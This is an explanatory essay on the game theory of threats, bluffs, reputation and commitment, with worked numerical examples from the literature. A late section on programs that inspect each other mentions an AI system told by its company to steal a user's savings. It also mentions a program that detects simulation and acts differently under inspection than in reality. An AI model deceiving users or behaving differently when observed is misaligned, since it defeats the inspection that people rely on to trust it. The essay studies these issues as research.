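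*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, in which both of Fearon's kinds of signal made a country seem more resolved. The politicians differed considerably in how convincing they found the signals, and these differences depended on their general attitudes to foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

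Misreading can matter more for signals that sink a cost than for those that tie the threatener's hands. Suppose half of all targets refuse regardless, and a genuine threatener sinks a cost of 4 to convince the other half. If more than one in eleven of that half misread the signal and refuse, she loses on average by sending it. If she ties her hands instead, she gains on average even when four in five of them misread the signal.

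### What the size of a demand reveals

The size of a threatener's demand may reveal how willing she is to fight, even though a demand is only words. In 1859, Piedmont was inspiring revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, and Austria demanded that it disarm. Austria then rejected a compromise under which it would have pulled its own troops back from the border in return. The British ambassador concluded that he had "not the smallest hope" of Austria accepting any such deal. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, thinks the ambassador probably reasoned that Austria had given up a compromise that Piedmont was much more likely to accept, and so must be willing to fight for the larger demand.

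According to Trager, this reasoning is sound under two conditions. A compromise must be worth something to a threatener who would accept one, and targets must be less likely to accept the larger demand even if they believe the threat.

Suppose a threatener can demand either 10 or a compromise of 4, and targets accept the compromise nine times in ten and the full demand four times in ten. A bluffer loses 2 if the target refuses. She averages 3.4 by asking for the compromise and 2.8 by asking for everything, so she asks for the compromise. Suppose a genuine threatener loses 1 if the target refuses and values the compromise at only 1. She averages 0.8 by asking for the compromise and 3.4 by asking for everything, so she asks for everything. The target can then infer that a full demand comes from a genuine threatener. If targets instead accepted the full demand eight times in ten, a bluffer would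 average 7.6 by asking for everything. She would then make the full demand too, and targets could not use its size to identify bluffers.

Trager also applies the idea to the Gulf War. In February 1991, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which would have forced Iraq to abandon equipment. Iraq was very unlikely to agree. The demand made Iraq less likely to withdraw even on its own timetable, since troops leaving their prepared positions would have been easier to attack. So Iraq could infer that the faster timetable mattered a great deal to the Americans. Iraq refused, and the ground war began. Trager grants that governments can use many other signals.

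### Feigned weakness

A target can't safely refuse a threatener just because they sent no costly signal, since genuine threateners sometimes don't send one even when they could. The United States roughly assumed otherwise in the autumn of 1950, when it was deciding whether to push into North Korea. China had threatened to intervene, but mostly through propaganda and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, and it seemed to have made few of the preparations that a serious threat would require. In late November, American commanders estimated that China had no more than about 70,000 "volunteers" in Korea, facing more than 440,000 UN troops. China had actually moved over 300,000 soldiers into the country, hiding them by day under orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. These soldiers defeated the UN offensive that began on November 24.

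Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain, because a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the UN forces to stop. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that showing its strength might have helped China deter the Americans, but would have left them better prepared for the war if deterrence failed. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, makes a similar argument, and adds that a state may hide its resolve even when the other side would have given in if it had known of that resolve.

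In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand, and the other accepts it or goes to war, with or without arming further. Suppose arming costs 8 percent of what is at stake and cuts a strong opponent's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, but a weak opponent's only from 0.2 to 0.17. Arming is then worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent is strong exceeds about 0.29.

A strong side that makes a large demand reveals its strength and has to fight an armed opponent if the demand fails. So it sometimes makes the smaller demand that a weak side would make. If strong and weak sides are equally common and each side's cost of war is 5 percent of the stakes, a strong side does this about 42 percent of the time. A side that makes the small demand then has a 29 percent chance of being strong, just low enough that its opponent doesn't arm.

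In this model, the strong side feigns weakness less often as surprise becomes more valuable, because the opponent has more to fear from being caught unprepared and arms on weaker suspicion. If its chance of beating an unarmed opponent rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the strong side feigns weakness only about 23 percent of the time.

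## Learning from past behaviour and from delay

A target may also know how the threatener has behaved before. If she has carried out her threat every time someone refused to yield, he has a reason to believe the next one. But a threatener who wants later targets to yield has a reason to build such a record even if she dislikes carrying out threats.

This reason disappears in Selten's chain-store game, because everyone is certain that the store loses by fighting a price war. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a very small doubt about whether the store loses can restore the reason.

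### How a small doubt deters

Suppose the rivals think the store is probably an ordinary one with Selten's payoffs, but that there is a small chance it enjoys price wars and will fight everyone who enters. If the store ever gives in, it reveals that it is ordinary, and every later rival enters. An ordinary store therefore fights too, as long as enough rivals remain.

Let b be the probability of a price war at which a rival does equally well by entering and by staying out. In Selten's game b is 1/2, because a rival gets 1 by staying out and either 2 or 0 by entering. For the target of a threat, b is the yielding threshold d/h, which is 0.1 in the running example.

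Only a store that enjoys fighting would fight the last rival, so he stays out if he thinks the probability p of facing such a store is above b. An ordinary store might fight the second-to-last rival to frighten the last one. If p is below b, it does so just often enough that, after a fight, the probability that the store enjoys fighting is b. By Bayes's rule, the total chance of a fight is then p/b. The second-to-last rival stays out if p/b is above b, which means p is above b². The same argument works for each earlier rival, so when n rivals remain, the next one stays out if p is above bⁿ.

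| Targets left, including this one | p needed in Selten's game | p needed in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/100 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/1,000 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/100,000 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/10,000,000,000 |

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which b is 1/2 and p starts at 1/10. With Selten's 20 towns and his payoffs, the game goes as follows.

| Town | Rival | Ordinary store, if he enters | p after a fight |
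|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | Stays out | Always fights | 0.1 |
| 17 | Stays out | Fights 78% of the time | 0.125 |
| 18 | Enters | Fights 33% of the time | 0.25 |
| 19, after a fight in 18 | Enters one time in three | Fights 33% of the time | 0.5 |
| 20, after fights in 18 and 19 | Enters one time in three | Gives in | – |

An ordinary store earns 91 on average, compared with 40 when its rivals are certain it doesn't enjoy fighting. Even if the rivals think there is only one chance in a thousand that the store enjoys fighting, the first eleven stay out and it earns 73.

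The formula bⁿ holds when the store gains more from keeping one rival out than it loses in a price war. In Selten's game it gains 3 and loses 2. A threatener with c = 20 does not meet this condition, because compared with backing down, she gains 12 if the target yields and loses 18 if she carries out the threat. Kreps and Wilson report that the last few encounters are then more complicated, but that early targets still yield if the series is long enough. She must also care enough about the future. With Selten's payoffs, a store that valued the next town's profits at less than 40 percent of this town's would give in to the first rival who entered.

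*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981) reaches similar results in a different way. In its model, every ordinary established firm loses money by fighting entrants, but the entrants suspect that the firm they face might always fight as a rule. As that suspicion shrinks towards zero, fights become less likely, but the chance that a fight would deter later entrants need not fall. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines once used to undercut newcomers. They also suggest that price wars with Maxwell House may have persuaded Procter & Gamble not to bring its Folger's coffee to New York.

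Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with pointing out that the store may fight even if every rival knows it dislikes fighting. As long as the rivals aren't sure that the others know this too, the store may fight to impress any who might still be in doubt.

### When a record is only imitation

Suppose the rival in town 5 enters by mistake and the store fights him. Both kinds of store would have fought, so the rival in town 6 learns nothing about which kind he faces, and p stays at 0.1. He should still stay out, because both kinds would fight him too. At this stage even an ordinary store's threat is genuine in the sense used here, although the store would rather not carry it out and will stop doing so once few rivals are left.

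A target may therefore learn little about a threatener's character from a long record of carried-out threats. Early targets can safely ignore her character, but it matters to the last few. The record begins to distinguish the two kinds of store once p is below b raised to the number of rivals still to come, because an ordinary store then sometimes gives in. In the example this happens in town 17. A fight in town 18 raises p from 0.1 to 0.25, and another in town 19 raises it to 0.5. A target who wants to know a threatener's character should look for threats she carried out when she had few later targets to impress.

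Some doubt remains even then. In the running example, suppose a threatener who imitates in this way carries out her threat against the second-to-last target. If p was below 0.1 beforehand, it rises only to 0.1, which leaves the last target undecided between yielding and refusing.

The model also gives a reason not to dismiss a threatener who has never carried out a threat. In the example, the first seventeen rivals all stay out, so the store reaches town 18 without having fought anyone.

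In practice a target seldom knows how many others will follow him. Milgrom and Roberts note that if the series never ends, a threat to fight can be credible even without any doubt about the firm, but many other equilibria also exist. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist using their own approach could make such a game come out in almost any way by choosing the right small doubt, and they say that game theory can't determine which doubt to choose. They also admit that they made reputation especially valuable by assuming that a single retreat destroys it.

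### Laboratory tests

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had one player act as the monopolist against a series of different entrants over eight periods. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single period by giving in, while "strong" ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, as Kreps and Wilson's theory predicts. They did so even in versions of the experiment without any strong monopolists to imitate. But the results contradicted several of the theory's more exact predictions.

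People may have fought in the versions without strong monopolists because they expected entrants to suspect that some players would fight anyway. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, found something similar in another reputation game, where a player could cooperate against his own interest. Behaviour roughly fitted the theory if they assumed that participants arrived with a "homemade" belief that about 17 percent of players would do so. If rivals thought there was a 17 percent chance that the chain store would fight anyway, they would stay out until only two of them were left.

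Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, then changed the borrowers' payoffs in a version of the same lending game. The borrowers' behaviour changed in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, and homemade beliefs could not explain it. People can easily violate the theory here because, in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, how often an ordinary store fights near the end depends on its rivals' payoffs and not on its own, while real people presumably consider their own.

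Fighting also deters entrants less in the laboratory than in the model. Beck (2024), in *The Dominance of Reputation in Continuous Time*, reports that in earlier experiments many entrants entered despite the incumbents' efforts. He suspected that one response per entrant was too little for others to learn from. In his own experiment, each incumbent met five entrants in turn, and an entrant needed 60 seconds of investment to enter the market. The incumbent had a high reputation from the first round when it could switch between fighting and tolerating the investment at any moment, but needed about three rounds to build one when both players could act only once a minute.

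### A reputation for honesty

A threatener can also have a reputation for meaning what she says. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argues that other states stop believing a government once they catch it bluffing, even in later disputes where it is willing to fight. Governments often give way on minor matters without making threats so that others will believe them about important ones. Unlike a store in the chain-store model, which loses its reputation by giving in, a government in Sartori's theory keeps its reputation for honesty if it gives in without having made a threat.

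The running example can show when this is enough to prevent bluffing. Suppose a threatener faces a long series of disputes. In one out of five she has c = 1 and would carry out a threat, and in the others she has c = 20 and would back down. Half of all targets always refuse, and the rest yield as long as nobody has caught her bluffing.

As before, a bluff is worth 4 on average and a genuine threat 4.5, which averages out to 0.9 per dispute over the whole series. A bluff has an even chance of being caught, so honesty is better for her only if others would disbelieve her for at least nine disputes after catching her. If only a tenth of targets refused regardless, a bluff would be worth 8.8 and would rarely be caught, so the disbelief would have to last for fifty disputes.

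The incentive to be honest depends on some targets refusing, because if everyone yields, a bluffer is never caught and her record looks the same as an honest threatener's. Suppose one extortionist has made twenty threats and collected every time, while another has made five, collected three times and carried out her threat both times a target refused. The first extortionist has a longer record, but it contains no evidence about what she does after a refusal.

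A record of refusals followed by harm may be strong evidence that an extortionist will carry out her threats. Suppose a target initially gives a probability of 0.2 that she always does so, and thinks that other extortionists carry out their threats one time in ten. Two refusals followed by harm raise that probability to 0.96. But this record should persuade him less if he knows that she expects many more targets, since she may have carried out both threats to build her record.

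### Whether states look at the record

Political scientists disagree about whether governments judge threats by an opponent's past behaviour. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders assessed their opponents' threats in several crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that they looked at the opponent's power and what it had at stake, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. For example, Nikita Khrushchev let ultimatums over Berlin lapse, but American and British officials did not conclude that they could ignore the next one.

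Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that studying crises is the wrong way to look for the effect of reputation, because leaders who start a crisis have already taken reputation into account. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked instead at which states were challenged, and found that states that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new disputes.

This is better evidence about the decision to start a dispute, but it can't fully show what caused the challenges. A state may back down because it is weak or doesn't care much about the issue, and either could also prompt another challenge. Statistical controls can account for these factors only as far as researchers can measure them. Press has the opposite problem, because a leader who says that an opponent "has no interest in fighting" may have formed that view partly from the opponent's past retreats.

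The two findings are compatible if leaders use the record mainly when they have little other information. A target who can see what means the threatener has and what she would lose in a fight has less need to infer them from her behaviour in another dispute, when the stakes may have been different. An anonymous extortionist offers no such information, so her record matters more if she has one.

People seem to invest in reputations when it makes sense to. In an experiment by Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter, participants invested more in reputation when they expected to play a game many times.

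### Counting the threats that were carried out

A government's record of carrying out threats to impose sanctions or tariffs can make it look much more or less trustworthy, depending on how the threats are counted. Suppose a government makes 100 such threats, 60 targets give in, and it punishes 25 of the 40 that refuse. It has carried out 25 percent of all its threats but 62.5 percent of those that were refused, and the second figure is the one a target needs when considering whether to refuse.

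That figure depends on which targets are counted as having refused. If 10 of the 60 targets that "gave in" made only token concessions, which let the government drop the threat without embarrassment, then it punished only 25 of 50 refusals.

American tariff policy in early 2025 shows how hard it can be to classify the outcome of a threat. In February the United States ordered tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, then suspended them for a month after both countries made promises about border security. It imposed them in March, and two days later exempted goods that met the terms of the three countries' trade agreement. This could count as a threat that succeeded, one that the government carried out, or one from which it largely retreated. A follow-through rate therefore means little unless analysts set a rule for such cases before they start counting.

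### What holding out reveals

Some threats, such as strikes and sieges, do their harm gradually, and both sides lose while the dispute continues. Each side can learn about the other from how long it holds out. Kreps and Wilson analyse a version of their game in which the store faces the same rival repeatedly, and neither is sure how much the other minds a price war. Both have a reputation to protect, and they play a game of chicken in which each usually holds out for one more round and occasionally gives in.

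Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, apply the same idea to two parties dividing something of value. Each party has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning it demands a fixed share and will never accept less. Ordinary parties pretend to be obstinate, and whoever drops the pretence first has in effect lost. Levin (2006), in notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a simplified version with convenient formulas.

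Suppose a union and a firm each demand 60 percent of the gains from a settlement, so the one that gives in gets 40 percent. Each week of delay reduces what each side will eventually receive by 5 percent. If an ordinary firm holds out for another week, it loses 5 percent of 40, or 2 points. If the union gives in, the firm gains 20 points. The firm is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in only if the union gives in at a rate of 2/20, or 10 percent a week. At a higher rate the firm would keep waiting, and at a lower rate it would give in at once.

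In general, if side i demands a share αᵢ, side j demands αⱼ, and j loses value at the rate rⱼ, then i gives in at the rate

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

Only an ordinary union ever gives in, so the longer this union holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If the probability that it is obstinate starts at z, it is z multiplied by e^(λt) after t weeks. With z = 0.1 for both sides, it rises as follows.

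| Weeks without agreement | Probability that the other side is obstinate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 1 |

Doubt ends after −ln(z)/λ weeks, here about 23. By then any ordinary union or firm would have given in, so if the dispute continues, both sides are obstinate and will never agree. The chance of this is z², or one in a hundred.

The firm and the union must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment. If the firm could prove itself obstinate first, an ordinary union would give in at that moment. But then an ordinary firm would never give in shortly before it, since it could win by waiting a little longer, so holding out would not prove that the firm was obstinate.

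The target learns by waiting, but the losses from delay offset everything it could hope to gain by holding out. On average, an ordinary union or firm in this example ends up with the equivalent of an immediate 40 percent, the same as if it had given in on the first day.

If one side is more likely to be obstinate, the other may give in immediately. Suppose the probability of being obstinate is 0.2 for the firm and still 0.1 for the union. The union then gives in at the start half the time. If it doesn't, the firm's estimate that the union is obstinate rises to 0.2 as well, and doubt ends after 16 weeks.

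Small differences in patience also matter a lot when obstinacy is rare. Suppose the union loses 6 percent a week, the firm loses 5, and both have the same chance of being obstinate. If that chance is one in a thousand, the union gives in at the start 68 percent of the time. If it is one in a million, the figure is 90 percent. Abreu and Gul show that as the chance of obstinacy goes to zero, delay disappears, and that the more patient side gets the larger share if there are enough different demands that an obstinate party might insist on.

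In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in the laboratory by adding obstinate bargainers to the game. The results broadly fitted the theory, and participants imitated the obstinate bargainers' demands.

When someone threatens a single blow at a deadline, however, delay suggests a bluff. Suppose a target refuses to pay although he puts the probability that the threat is genuine at p = 0.2, and he believes four out of five genuine threateners would strike within a day. If a day passes without harm, p falls to about 0.05, which is below his threshold of 0.1. If the threatener then sets a new deadline and repeats her demand, he should refuse again, unless he has some other explanation for the delay.

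## Inspecting the threatener's intentions or program

Costly signals, track records and delay are indirect evidence of what a threatener will do after a refusal. A target may sometimes be able to examine the threatener's intentions more directly, by reading a person's face or a computer program's code.

### Translucent people

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier described people as "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions more often than they would by chance, but not always. He needed this claim to answer Parfit's objection that people may benefit from being disposed to keep promises or carry out threats, but would benefit even more from appearing to have the disposition while remaining free to act as they like. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep up this pretence.

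Whether he is right depends on how often the pretence works. Suppose a threatener with c = 20 turns herself into a threat-fulfiller, and 80 percent of targets notice and yield. She gains 10 from each target who yields and loses 20 on each who refuses, for an average gain of 4. If she only pretended and fooled 20 percent of targets, she would average 0.4. Pretending would be better only if she could fool more than half of them.

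Gauthier later gave up the claim that people could not deceive others, and suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would still outweigh the costs. Parfit asks what those benefits are if insincere promises work just as well. This question is even harder to answer for threats, since a sincere threatener loses 20 and gains nothing if her target refuses.

*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that evolution could not have given people a visible mark of their real dispositions. An obvious difficulty is that anyone who had the mark without the disposition would do better than someone who had both.

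### Programs that read each other

Computer programs could be far easier to read than faces. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, which *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarizes. In this setup, each player's plan is a program that acts for them and can read the other program's code.

Tennenholtz applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects.

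The threat game has at least two program equilibria when c = 20. In one, the threatener's program makes the threat and carries it out after any refusal. The target's program yields if her code would carry out the threat, and otherwise refuses. He loses 10, but he would lose 100 with any program that refused. In the other equilibrium, his program refuses every threat. Her program makes no threat if his code always refuses, and otherwise makes the threat and carries it out if he refuses. Neither player loses anything, and she would lose at least 2 by submitting a program that threatened him.

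The target can recognize a bluff in both equilibria, but in the first he pays anyway. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general theorem about such games. In the running example, it allows any average payment from 0 to 10.

Comparing code letter by letter is also fragile, because a stray space would turn cooperation into defection. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an alternative: a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With a probability of 5 percent, the chain of simulations stops after 20 levels on average.

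### Why nobody can read every program

No inspector can always tell from a program's code what it will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, and Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about what programs do.

No checker can perfectly predict, from the code of any program, whether the program would carry out its threat after a refusal. To prove this, suppose someone has written such a checker, which outputs "genuine" if the program would carry out the threat and "bluff" if it would not. A threatener could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, backing down if the output is "genuine" and carrying out the threat if it is "bluff". The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

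The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but many programs are easy to understand. Anyone who knows the language can follow three lines of code that wait until noon, check for a payment and publish a file if none has arrived. If a language doesn't allow open-ended loops, all its programs finish, and a checker could in principle run any of them on every possible input. A deadline also helps. An inspector who knows what inputs a program will receive can find out whether it would carry out the threat within an hour by running a copy for an hour's worth of steps.

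A checker can also output "can't tell". The target might then treat unreadable programs as probable bluffs, which would give genuine threateners a reason to write readable ones.

Neural networks pose a more practical problem because an inspector can run them but may be unable to find their commitments among millions of numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

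Even simple agents can't always both see each other's choices before making their own. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If both could see the other's choice first, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the losing player would have chosen the other side. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* calls complete transparency of decision procedures logically inconsistent and proposes a model of partial transparency that avoids the problem.

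### Paying to look

Inspection usually takes resources, so the target must decide whether it is worthwhile. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from the company Bobble manage her savings of 100,000 dollars. If the system is honest, she and Bobble each gain 25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, she loses everything. For 7,000 dollars, she can have a programmer simulate the system first. If she always did this, Bobble would have to be honest. But then she could save the fee by trusting the system without checking, which would let Bobble steal. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates the system five times in six and Bobble steals 7 percent of the time. On average, she gains 16,250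 and Bobble gains 25,000. In another, Alice rejects the system without simulating it, and Bobble would probably have stolen if she had accepted.

When Bobble steals 7 percent of the time, looking saves Alice 7,000 dollars on average, exactly what it costs. If looking cost 3,000 dollars, she would look just as often, but Bobble would steal only 3 percent of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the 50 genuine threateners and 950 bluffers described earlier. Suppose the target can pay 2 to find out whether a threat is genuine. In equilibrium he checks five threats in six, and pays the threatener unless he has found a bluff. One threat in five is then a bluff, so checking saves him 2 on average, the same as the fee. Only about a dozen bluffers make threats, compared with 450 when he could not check. His loss per potential threatener falls from 5 to about 0.6, and each genuine threatener gains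 10 instead of less than 1.

This result assumes that the bluffers can't change what they would do after a refusal. If they can rewrite their own programs, inspection gives them a reason to. Kovařík and colleagues show that when the simulator is sure to look, the other player in effect moves first and can choose the commitment that suits her best. In games like the threat game, this removes the equilibrium the simulator would have preferred. If all 950 bluffers could freely make their threats genuine, all 1,000 potential threateners would make threats, and the target would confirm that each was genuine and pay. He would lose 10 per potential threatener, twice as much as if he could not look.

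Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulator always makes the best response to what he learns, so he can't refuse a genuine threat on principle. In practice a threatener might supply fake code, or change the code after sharing it. A program that could detect when it was in a simulation might carry out the threat there and back down in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton's design guards against this by hiding from each program how many levels deep in the simulations it is.

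### Bagwell's objection

Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in observing a commitment can make it worthless to the person who makes it. An inspection that is right 99 percent of the time may therefore be much less useful to that person than a perfect one.

To apply his argument to a threat, suppose the threatener with c = 20 has already made her demand and can now give up 1 unit of payoff to bind herself to carry out the threat. Her payoffs are as follows.

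| | He yields | He refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She binds herself | 9 | −21 |
| She does not | 10 | −2 |

If the target can see perfectly whether the threatener has bound herself to carry out the threat, he yields when she has and refuses when she hasn't. She therefore binds herself and gains 9.

If his inspection gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, it is no longer an equilibrium for her to bind herself every time. If it were, he would know before looking that she had bound herself, so he would treat any contrary result as an error and yield anyway. But if he yields whatever the inspection shows, her payoff is 1 higher when she doesn't bind herself. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning without random choices, is for her to leave herself free and for him to refuse whatever he sees. The argument works for any error rate above zero.

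It does require binding to cost something. If binding were free, she would have no reason to skip it and could keep binding herself and collecting 10.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, used Bagwell's idea to challenge Kreps and Wilson's explanation of how a small doubt can deter a chain store's rivals. In their version, there is a small chance that the store can commit itself in advance to a plan for every town, and the rivals observe the plan with slight noise. In the last town where the plan calls for a price war, an ordinary store would give in. Until then it would have copied the plan, so the rival there has learned nothing about which kind of store he faces. He therefore enters, and the price war achieves nothing. A store choosing its plan would leave that price war out, and then, by the same reasoning, the one before it, until none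 remained. This objection doesn't affect a store that enjoys price wars, since it never had to choose a commitment.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. His game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the threat example, she binds herself 11 times in 12. He yields whenever the inspection indicates that she has, and about 91 percent of the time when it indicates that she hasn't. Because she sometimes leaves herself free, a negative result now lowers his probability that the threat is genuine to exactly 0.1, where he is willing either to yield or to refuse. She gains 8.97 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. With an error rate of 10 percent, she would bind herself only half the time but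 still gain about 8.6.

In a third equilibrium, the threatener commits herself less than once in 800 threats. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, also finds three equilibria in Bagwell's example when the signal is 99 percent accurate. The equilibrium with frequent commitment disappears if accuracy falls below 75 percent.

Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium with frequent commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter find their method unusual because the usual criteria favour the pure equilibrium, where each player would lose by changing their behaviour, while players in a mixed equilibrium would lose nothing by changing theirs.

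Laboratory evidence favours van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a two-stage game modelled on competition between firms, in which the first mover could commit to an aggressive choice. When the signal was 99 percent accurate, 13 of 20 first movers committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. When it was 90 percent accurate, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. In the noisy games, second movers who saw a signal of commitment acted against it in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly treated the signal as the action itself, and first movers learned to rely on this. The experiment did not involve threats, but if targets took an inspection report at face value, commitment would benefit the threatener in the same way.

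A small fee for checking whether the threatener is committed causes a similar problem, since a target who is already sure that she is has no reason to pay it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such a fee gives the players the same payoffs as if nobody could observe the commitment. Commitment regains its value in models where the players are less than perfectly rational.

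Random choices can help here too. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the second mover can buy a more precise signal. If the target in the threat example could pay 2 for a perfect inspection, there would be an equilibrium in which the threatener binds herself four times in five and the target inspects only once in twelve. She would gain 9, the same as if he could see everything for free.

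### What a threatener would reveal

A threatener can usually refuse an inspection, and the target must then decide what the refusal implies. The classic result, which DiGiovanni and Clifton trace to 1981 work by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, is that refusing reveals what the threatener wanted to hide. Suppose every threatener is genuine, but the harm they can do is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and the target will pay up to the harm he expects. If nobody proved anything, he would expect 60, so threateners who could do 80 or 100 would prove it. The average for the rest would then be 40, so the one who could do 60 would prove it too. The average would then fall to 30, so the one who could do 40 would also prove it. The target can conclude that anyone still silent can do only 20. Economists call this "unraveling".

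If genuine threateners could always prove their intentions with no loss to themselves, the target could likewise refuse anyone who didn't. But some may have no way to prove them. Suppose only 25 of the 50 genuine threateners can. The other 25 make their threats without proof, and in equilibrium 225 bluffers do the same. One in ten of these unproven threats is still genuine, so the target is no surer about them than he was when nobody could prove anything, though he receives half as many.

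A threatener's failure to offer proof is also uninformative when the target would pay anyway. If a fifth of potential threateners are genuine, there is an equilibrium in which the target pays without proof, so genuine threateners gain nothing by providing it. In another equilibrium, all genuine threateners provide proof and the target refuses anyone who doesn't. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies when people with evidence can do as well by withholding some of it as they could by committing in advance to what they would reveal. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) adds that being able to provide evidence can leave a person worse off in some equilibria. In this example, bluffers lose in the second equilibrium because the target expects proof they can't give.

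A genuine threatener may also refuse an inspection because it would reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine two countries on the verge of war over territory. One doesn't know whether the other's army is strong. Its inspectors could find out, but they would also learn the location of a weak point, which their country could then attack. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, receive an offer that suits a weak one, and go to war. In the running example with 50 genuine threateners, one who can prove her threat gains 10 if she proves it and less than 1 if she doesn't, so she would withhold the proof only if it exposed her to a loss of more than about 9.

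DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. The strong country could use a device that admits inspectors only if the other country's device has committed that country to make a suitable offer and not exploit the weak point. They prove that such devices make efficient outcomes possible in equilibrium, which here means avoiding the war. If a target offered to inspect a threatener on such terms and she still refused, he would have more reason to suspect a bluff, because she could no longer give the risk of exposure as her reason for refusing.

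For AI agents, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a sealed box in which copies of both agents read each other's full code and report only what each side has agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Each side must still show that the code it shares actually controls its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no human institutions or AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that the scheme requires.

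### Who gains from transparency

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can simulate each other perfectly. Two outcomes seem equally plausible. The target may refuse because the threatener will foresee this and leave him alone, or the threatener may commit to carrying out the threat, and the target will foresee this and pay. The results for the running example differ just as widely.

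| Situation, with 50 genuine threateners in 1,000 | Threats made | Target's loss per potential threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The target can't inspect anyone | 500 | 5 |
| He can inspect for 2, and bluffers can't bind themselves | about 62 | 0.6 |
| He can inspect for free, and bluffers can bind themselves for free | 1,000 | 10 |
| Threateners can see that he has bound himself to refuse | 0 | 0 |

Being the better predictor may be a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that if an AI system could predict people perfectly but they couldn't predict it, the people might benefit, because the AI could verify their commitments but they couldn't verify the AI's. A target who can't commit to a response might also prefer to observe less. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves that in simple signalling games where the receiver has only two actions, choosing how much to observe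 can be as good for him as the ability to commit to a response.

Better prediction can therefore help either side. It lets the target safely refuse bluffs, but it also lets a threatener who has committed to carrying out her threat prove it, which gives the target a stronger reason to give in than he would have if he were unsure.

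## How real targets check anonymous extortion threats

The target of an anonymous extortion demand may have only a message and a deadline. He usually has no code to inspect and no reliable record of the sender's earlier threats. What he can check depends on the kind of extortion, and from most checks he learns more about whether the sender could carry out the threat than about whether she would.

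### Judging by voice and manner

If the threatener phones, the target can try to hear whether she is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, recognizing 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies.

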